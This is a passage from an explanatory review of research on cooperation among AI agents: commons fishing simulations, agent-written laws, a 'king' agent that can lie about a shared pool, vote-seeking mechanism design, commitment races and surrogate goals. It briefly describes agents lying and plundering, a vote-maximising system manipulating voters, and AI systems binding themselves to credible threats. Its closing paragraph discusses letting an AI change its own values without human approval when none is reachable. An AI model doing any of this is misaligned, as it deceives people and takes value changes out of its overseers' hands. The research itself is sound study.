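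Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with instructions to be honest.

| Leadership | Runs that survived | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 118 |
| Elected leader | 63% | 179 |
| Permanent leader, cares about the group and itself | 90% | 221 |
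| Permanent leader, altruistic | 80% | 182 |
| Permanent leader, cares about itself | 40% | 165 |
| Permanent leader, competitive | 0% | 101 |

Groups did better under a good permanent leader than with elections. Elections helped by keeping out bad leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes. This is an advantage for a group that can't tell in advance which members would lead well.

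The comparison with leaderless groups is less informative. Those groups contained only neutral agents, whereas the groups with elections included some agents that were told to care about others, and these agents also fished but took little. The mix of candidates made a large difference. When most candidates cared about the group, 90% of groups survived, compared with 50% when the four types were equally represented. Some of the benefit that Faulkner and colleagues credit to elections therefore probably came from adding agents that cared about others.

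### Laws that agents write for themselves

An elected leader could only recommend a catch. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents pass laws that the simulation carried out. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and each had to consume seven units per round or drop out for good. After each round, any agent could propose a law, written as a short Python program. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker tested each proposal and showed its immediate effects, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it.

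Rehm tested eight models, five times each. When the lake could easily feed everyone, 75% of the self-governing groups lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of groups that could only talk. The difference is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In a second lake, the sustainable catch gradually fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Self-government hardly helped, with 2.5% of groups avoiding starvation under it and none without it. Across all the lakes, 17% of proposed bills had previews that named someone to be expelled, but only 1.6% of those bills passed.

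The voters had some reason to reject bills that expelled members. In the failing lake, 91 of the 118 bills that named members to expel would have removed at least two at once, even though removing one early enough would have sufficed. Only one of those 91 bills passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and that group was the only one in this condition to avoid starvation.

Other changes worked better. When groups started with 100 units in a common treasury, 27.5% avoided starvation, and nearly all of those kept all five members by sharing the reserve. The same share avoided starvation when the models could reason at length, but every successful group had expelled someone. When one agent could make laws without a vote, the rate was 15%, which is higher than without the change, but the difference could be due to chance.

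Rehm then took one expulsion law from these runs and put slightly different versions to a vote. When the preview named the agent to be expelled, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the same expulsion was delayed to a later round and the preview therefore showed no one being expelled. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference, because two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons.

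Adding one sentence could change the vote just as much. In the failing lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time when reminded of their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when advised to follow their own interest. A majority vote among such agents is therefore weak evidence that a law is in their interest, or even that they would approve it again.

### One agent with the power to take the rest

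Real users of a resource rarely have equal power. A farmer upstream can take irrigation water before it reaches anyone else, and an AI agent with administrator rights could do the same with computing time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people.

Four agents share a pool of $120. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to $120. Ordinary agents can each take up to $30. A *boss* can also take up to $30 but moves last and sees what the others took. A *king* also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

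| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores under equal power are high partly because the game is easier than GovSim's. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool, so overuse brings only a small immediate gain.

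Under the same payoffs, plundering the pool is usually a mistake even for a selfish king. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. GPT-4o's kings seem to have played accordingly. In one run that survived, the king took little until the final round, then took a large share. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round.

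The agents failed partly through impatience, as with the energy reserve. But one impatient agent can do less damage when agents have equal power, and the ordinary agents could not fine, replace or refuse a king. By contrast, an elected leader in the experiment by Faulkner and colleagues faced a new vote every round.

### Hundreds of agents that never meet twice

The groups described so far had at most 20 members, but a popular online service may have thousands of AI agents among its users. To study larger populations with less computation, Willis and colleagues had three small models write strategies in words and then turn them into code. They instructed the models to write half the strategies to serve the group and half to serve the individual player. The programs were given the number of others who had cooperated in the last round, but not their identities, and they couldn't communicate.

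Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each deployed one model with one type of instruction. The users played in random groups of 4 or 64, compared their payoffs with others' and often copied the set-up of someone who had done better. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 56% of the instructions ended up cooperative and users achieved 91% of the possible welfare. With groups of 64, those figures were 19% and 15%. In a public goods game, users achieved 65% of the possible welfare in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64.

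Small groups offer some protection against selfishness because a few of them will happen to contain only cooperators, and others copy those groups when they see them do well. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperators, and each selfish member bears only a small part of the damage it causes. Copying successful neighbours then spreads selfishness, much as it destabilised the smaller groups that Gupta and colleagues studied.

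This setting is deliberately bleak, with no communication, punishment or reputation. Willis and colleagues present it as a reason to build such institutions before large numbers of agents share a resource. Nobody has yet shown that the rules that helped groups of five or eight language models also work for hundreds. The closest evidence comes from Faulkner and colleagues, whose groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents survived in 90% of runs with elected leaders and in none without leaders.

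### Rules that an AI designs for people

AI can also propose the rules under which people share. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to divide the proceeds of a joint investment. Four players started with unequal amounts, and each decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back.

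People disagree about which rule is fair. Suppose a rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, a poor player puts in both of their coins, and the fund grows by 60% to 11.2. An equal split gives each player 5.6. Dividing the fund in proportion to the amount each put in gives the rich player 8 and the poor one 3.2. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each put in gives the rich player 3.7 and the poor one 7.5.

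Koster and colleagues judged rules by the players' votes. They recorded people playing and voting, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win as many votes as possible from these simulated players. New groups of people played under both the learned rule and a rule designed by humans, and voted for the one they preferred. The learned rule won a majority against each of the three rules above.

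It came closest to the third, since it rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed. But it was harsher on free-riders, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and gave everyone a reason to contribute.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues studied a resource that can run out. In each round, a planner distributed resources from a common pool, and players chose how much to return with interest and how much to keep. Free-riders could drain the pool if the planner gave to everyone regardless of what they returned, but players who fell behind could be shut out if it gave strictly in proportion to what each had returned.

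The learned planner avoided both problems. It was more generous when the pool was full than when it was low. It gave less to players who had kept too much, but only for a while, so they could earn larger shares again. People produced a larger surplus under this planner than under either of the simpler rules, and shared it fairly equally. These temporary cuts resemble the graduated, forgiving punishment that Ostrom found in many long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems, although the planner learned them from simulated players.

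### Whether winning votes makes a rule legitimate

A majority can vote for a rule that benefits them at a minority's expense. Suppose one player has 10 coins and three have 2 each. If all of them contribute everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed gives everyone 6.4, so the three poorer players more than triple their coins while the rich one loses 3.6. Dividing it in proportion to the number of coins contributed would leave all four 60% better off, but the three poorer players would still prefer the first rule and could outvote the fourth. Majority approval therefore doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, let alone a cooperative equilibrium in the sense used so far.

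Whether this outcome is unfair depends on whether the rich player had a right to the larger starting amount, which in the experiment was assigned by luck. The rich minority also has some protection because contributions are voluntary. If the rich player keeps all 10 coins, the others get 3.2 each instead of 6.4, so a system that seeks votes has a reason to keep the rich player contributing. Most taxes give people no such choice, so a government using this method would need other safeguards. It could, for example, reject any rule that leaves someone worse off than before, but then it would have to accept the existing distribution of wealth.

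Another objection is that people can't properly consent to a rule that only a neural network can apply. The follow-up study by Koster and colleagues answers this well for simple games. They examined what the planner did and wrote an explainable version that performed about as well and was more popular with players. But a policy with hundreds of inputs may be much harder to summarise, and a simplified version could leave out the cases in which someone suffers.

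The designers of a system also choose what it maximises. Koster and colleagues argued in 2022 that votes mean AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose the values themselves. Researchers still decide who votes, which rules compete and what information the voters see. In the follow-up, the researchers also chose the planner's goal, which was to maximise the players' total return.

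A system that maximises votes could also learn to influence voters instead of serving them. In Rehm's experiment, language models were far more willing to pass an expulsion if it took effect only in a later round, which shows how easily the form of a proposal can sway them. People may be harder to sway, but they too vote on descriptions of rules. Those in the 2022 experiment had played under both rules before choosing, which is a much better test than reading about them. Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way of finding promising rules for people to consider, not as a plan for putting AI in charge of public policy.

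## Commitments that help every side without settling who would have won

Most of the remedies so far depend on someone being able to make a binding commitment. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know that they will probably defect without an agreement, so they can easily see that mutual cooperation would be better. In other games, the players disagree about what would happen without an agreement, and therefore about which agreements are worth accepting. In those games, the power to commit can make conflict more likely.

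### How commitments can cause a crash

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver either dares (goes straight) or swerves.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse. If both are confident, no agreement on a single outcome can satisfy them, because each expects 5 and no outcome gives them more than 6 in total. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, since even a nervous driver gains by claiming to be confident.

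Now suppose each driver can lock their steering wheel in full view of the other. If only one does, the other swerves and the driver who locked gets 5. If both lock at the same moment, they crash. If neither locks and both swerve, each gets 3. Locking is therefore the better choice for a driver who thinks the chance that the other is locking is less than one in six. Both drivers can reasonably believe this and be wrong.

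*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its options are bad because of someone else's malicious behaviour, so it gives way to anyone who commits first. Its best protection is to commit before the others do, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both can lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the two demands turn out to be incompatible. But a system that knows the other has made this promise can demand a lot and wait for the other to back down, so each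 has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

Greater intelligence may not prevent disaster in a commitment race, because disaster can happen without either side making a mistake. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being pressured if it made its own commitment before simulating the other side. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

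Transparency can help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device while it is still being built. But transparency also gives a driver more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because others can see it happen.

Commitments can also make threats believable. Among people, the law limits this somewhat because, as Clifton notes, a threatener typically can't ask the authorities to lock them up if they fail to carry out the threat. An AI system that could bind itself through its own code wouldn't need the authorities to enforce its threat.

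### Keeping the contest but making it less destructive

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a kind of commitment that leaves open who would have won. In the main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will send one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

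The countries don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can jointly tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. They could enforce this by cutting the commissions' pay after a clash by as much as a war would have. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should decide the same way. If they would have started a war, the leaders clash instead and each country gets 1. Otherwise, each country gets what it would have got anyway.

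Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, because if a country sends an army against an unarmed opponent, it gets 5 and the opponent gets −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other's code can make such instructions an equilibrium.

This arrangement is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have been played. The argument needs no probabilities, but it relies on two assumptions:

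1. Players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that earns less than some other action whatever the others do. Removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play.
2. Players treat games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling here means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

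The same reasoning can guide an outsider who chooses a game for others. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine deciding whether two friends should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how the friends would play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer consider equilibrium selection "probably unsolvable". Choosing between two versions of Chicken with the same structure is easier if one pays both friends more in every outcome.

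### A less costly game of Chicken

The two countries needed commissions whose incentives they could change. Players who make their own decisions can use a *token game* instead. Each writes down a move, and they reveal the moves at the same time. The moves affect the real game only because the players have committed in advance to a specific action there for each possible result.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, the second driver has a third action, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Swerving always earns the second driver more than conceding, so by the first assumption the second driver never concedes in the original game. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, which the drivers can divide.

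| Moves in the token game | What the drivers then do | New payoffs | Original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares, second swerves | Second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| First swerves, second dares | Second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both swerve | Second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Both dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

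The arrangement changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the new game has the same structure as the original. When both drivers dare, each loses 2 on average instead of 9. A driver who would have won still gets 5, so has no reason to refuse.

The rescaling matters because it keeps the drivers' incentives the same. In both games, daring is the better choice if the other driver dares less than one time in six. If the drivers had cut the loss from a crash to 2 and left the other payoffs alone, this threshold would have risen to 40%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they would then crash in 16% of meetings instead of about 3%, and each driver's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. The token game instead raises the average payoff to 3.83.

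The drivers must also be prepared to crash for real if the token game and the lottery require it. If they expected to call off the crash, daring would be less risky and they would dare more often.

### Payments, destroyed money and outside bettors

Without payments, the players in a token game can only use outcomes of the original game or lotteries over them. Payments let them divide the total payoff however they like, which can help even if the game has no dominated action like conceding. But the benefit may go to only one player. Suppose the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone, and nobody can concede. The best arrangement then raises the first driver's payoff after a clash from −9 to −6 and leaves the second driver's payoffs unchanged.

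The second driver can't gain because the outcome with payoffs of 6 and 1 already has the highest total. Raising either payoff would mean lowering the other, so the second driver's 1 has to stay the same. Some of that driver's other payoffs are above 1 and some are below, so any rescaling that keeps 1 fixed and raises the payoffs on one side lowers those on the other.

Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. If the available outcomes would give a player more than the rescaled game allows, the player can destroy the excess so that the new game keeps the structure of the old one. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in two-player games where an ordinary token game can't help, destroying payoff can benefit only one of the players.

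The most unusual proposal brings in an outside bettor. In the first version of Chicken above, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the drivers can't improve anything. The drivers agree that if both dare in the token game, they will both swerve in reality and pay the bettor a total of 24. Each driver then ends up with −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the bettor the right to this payment beforehand.

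If each driver dares one time in six, they clash and owe the payment of 24 one time in 36, so the right to that payment is worth 2/3. If the bettor pays that much for it, each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens. This is the reverse of insurance, because the drivers receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out if they clash. The price has to stay secret until they have played, so that it doesn't influence their moves. The bettor must also have no way to influence the drivers, since someone who stands to gain 24 from a clash has a reason to provoke one.

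Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player, and checked how often safe Pareto improvements existed.

| Available commitment | Games with an improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Changing delegates' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8% |
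| Token game and destroying money | 10.6% | 8% |
| Token game and payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make improvements much more common, but most of those improvements help only one player. Payments also lead to more disagreement: in 8.4% of games, both players could gain from a token game with payments but preferred different versions of it, compared with 3.2% without payments. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any of them would work.

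### Promises that a court could check

It is difficult to prove that a delegate is following the goals it was given, and impossible if the decision takes place in someone's head. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can verify afterwards from what the players did. A court could enforce such commitments, or the players could keep them to protect their reputations.

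Token games without payments have this property. In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing. A token game can keep the winner's payoff at 5 on average and raise the loser's to 2, using a lottery over outcomes that neither country would normally choose. With probability 2/3, the winner's navy takes the whole seaway, which gives the winner 8 and the loser −1. With probability 1/3, the loser's navy takes it and the payoffs are swapped. The countries need a source of randomness that both can check, but nobody has to examine how either government makes decisions.

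Players can also promise not to use certain actions, as in the disarmament games described earlier. But deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. Checking whether a suitable token game exists is much easier.

In a third method, all the players reveal what they would have done and commit to replacing bad outcomes with better ones. If they can do this credibly, they can improve on the original game whenever it could end in an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. People would find it hard to prove what they would have done, but if a player is a computer program, the others could read its default behaviour in its code.

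### Renegotiating after incompatible demands

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses this property of programs. Each player in its model has beliefs, possibly wrong, about what the others will do, and chooses the program that would do best on average if those beliefs were right.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. This can easily happen if each assistant expects the other to give way. To avoid it, each principal can wrap the assistant's usual program in another one:

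```
if the other program can also renegotiate:
    work out what the two usual programs would do
    if that is wasteful and both programs propose
    the same improvement:
        carry out the improvement
    else:
        do what the usual program would do
else:
    run the usual program
```

If both assistants propose the third slot as a fallback, each principal gets 1 instead of nothing. Neither loses anything by adding the wrapper, as long as the other side doesn't treat the new program worse than the usual one.

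The two sides might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. A fixed rule then chooses from the outcomes that both accept. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under similar assumptions about punishment, the players have no reason to refuse a fallback that gives each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the fallback gives each principal a payoff of 1.

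This fallback is safe to offer because the other side gets no more from it than it would have got by giving way, so it isn't rewarded for holding out. But the principals get only 2 in total from the fallback, compared with 4 from either of the first two slots, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation can't guarantee them more.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what someone really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

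*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, the rival may carry out the threat, wasting $100 and hurting Bob's business.

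Suppose Bob makes his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on negative advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the rival the same amount and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats. But that would hurt the rival, who might respond by trying to commit first. A surrogate goal leaves the rival's prospects unchanged, and Bob doesn't have to work out who is in the stronger position. It doesn't protect him from extortion, though, since his agent may still agree to leave the market.

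### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and sampled 20 responses to measure how often a model gave in. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the first. They compared four methods:

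- **Simple prompt.** The instructions explain the surrogate goal and ask the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model first detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know about the surrogate goal when it responds.
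- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with further training for the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting money in situations that involve no threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 other scenarios in which someone's money might burn. The three-step method changed the models' responses by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason first and by more than 10 if it couldn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt also reduced Claude 3 Opus's scores on some general tests,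 mainly because the model more often refused to answer.

Overall, the three-step method seems the best of the four, but the test used old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, in April 2024. Some problems may therefore have disappeared. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its scenarios. Before Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Newer models would probably follow the simple prompt better. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in its informal experience, current models are still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

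The experiment also tested only one side of the interaction. The threats were fixed in advance, so the results can't show whether a real threatener would choose to burn money instead of buying advertisements.

### Whether the other side would believe it

A threatener will switch only if it believes that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. But burned money doesn't hurt Bob, so he would gain from an agent that claims to care about it but never gives in to threats to burn it. A rival who suspects this will threaten to buy advertisements instead, just as it would if the agent had no surrogate goal.

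The three-step method may be easier to verify than fine-tuning. An inspector could check that the software rewrites the threat and passes it to the same model that handles ordinary threats, without understanding the model. The inspector would still have to make sure that Bob runs this software. Token games avoid the problem if a court can enforce them, but someone who makes illegal threats is unlikely to sign an enforceable agreement about them.

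### Whether people and models would play the new game the same way

The second assumption seems reasonable if the payoffs include everything the players care about. In practice, a commission might take more risks when a clash would cost it a bonus than when it would start a real war. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated less when a prompt described how different two agents were instead of how similar. If players dare more often in the token game than they would have in the original, they can end up worse off.

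Renegotiation doesn't need this assumption, because the programs work out what would have happened and improve on that outcome directly. Instead, each player has to believe that the others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate.

The argument also has a gap even if the assumption holds. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default, but players may have other options. One of the two countries might prefer to tell its commission to demand the desert no matter what, hoping the other will give way. Oesterheld has asked why players would choose the improvement over such alternatives. The renegotiation result is a partial answer, because a player can add renegotiation to any program, including an aggressive one.

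### Whether cheaper failures invite more threats

If burning money costs the rival as much as advertising, the rival has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. Bob can create a reason by choosing a surrogate threat that is slightly cheaper to carry out, but this strengthens the rival's position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses the effect with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If a fully credible threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, the target pays (*T* − *C*)/2 to avoid it.

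Suppose an ordinary threat would do $300 of damage and cost the threatener $100 to carry out. The target then pays $100. If the surrogate threat costs $80 to carry out, the target pays $110. The surrogate goal is still worth the extra $10 if the two sides fail to reach a deal more than about 3% of the time, because each failure would otherwise cost the target $300. However, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that the threatener may have private information about its own costs, so the target can't be sure how large a discount to offer and may offer too much.

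A harder problem is that people may behave differently in advance because they expect failures to be harmless. A company that plans to give its AI a surrogate goal might first train it to refuse more demands. Its rivals would then face a tougher opponent and have less reason to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects them to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It is considering two tests of this. One is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and the other is that they must not depend on whether the agent expected the other side to.

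An agent can meet the second condition by adopting the surrogate goal before making any other commitments. It then already cares about the surrogate goal when it decides what to demand, and it has as much to lose from a failed negotiation as before. Developers could rule out this option by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. The AI would then be unable to adopt a surrogate goal in a war that left no humans to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human. Developers would have to define that exception narrowly enough that an AI couldn't use it to justify other changes to its values.
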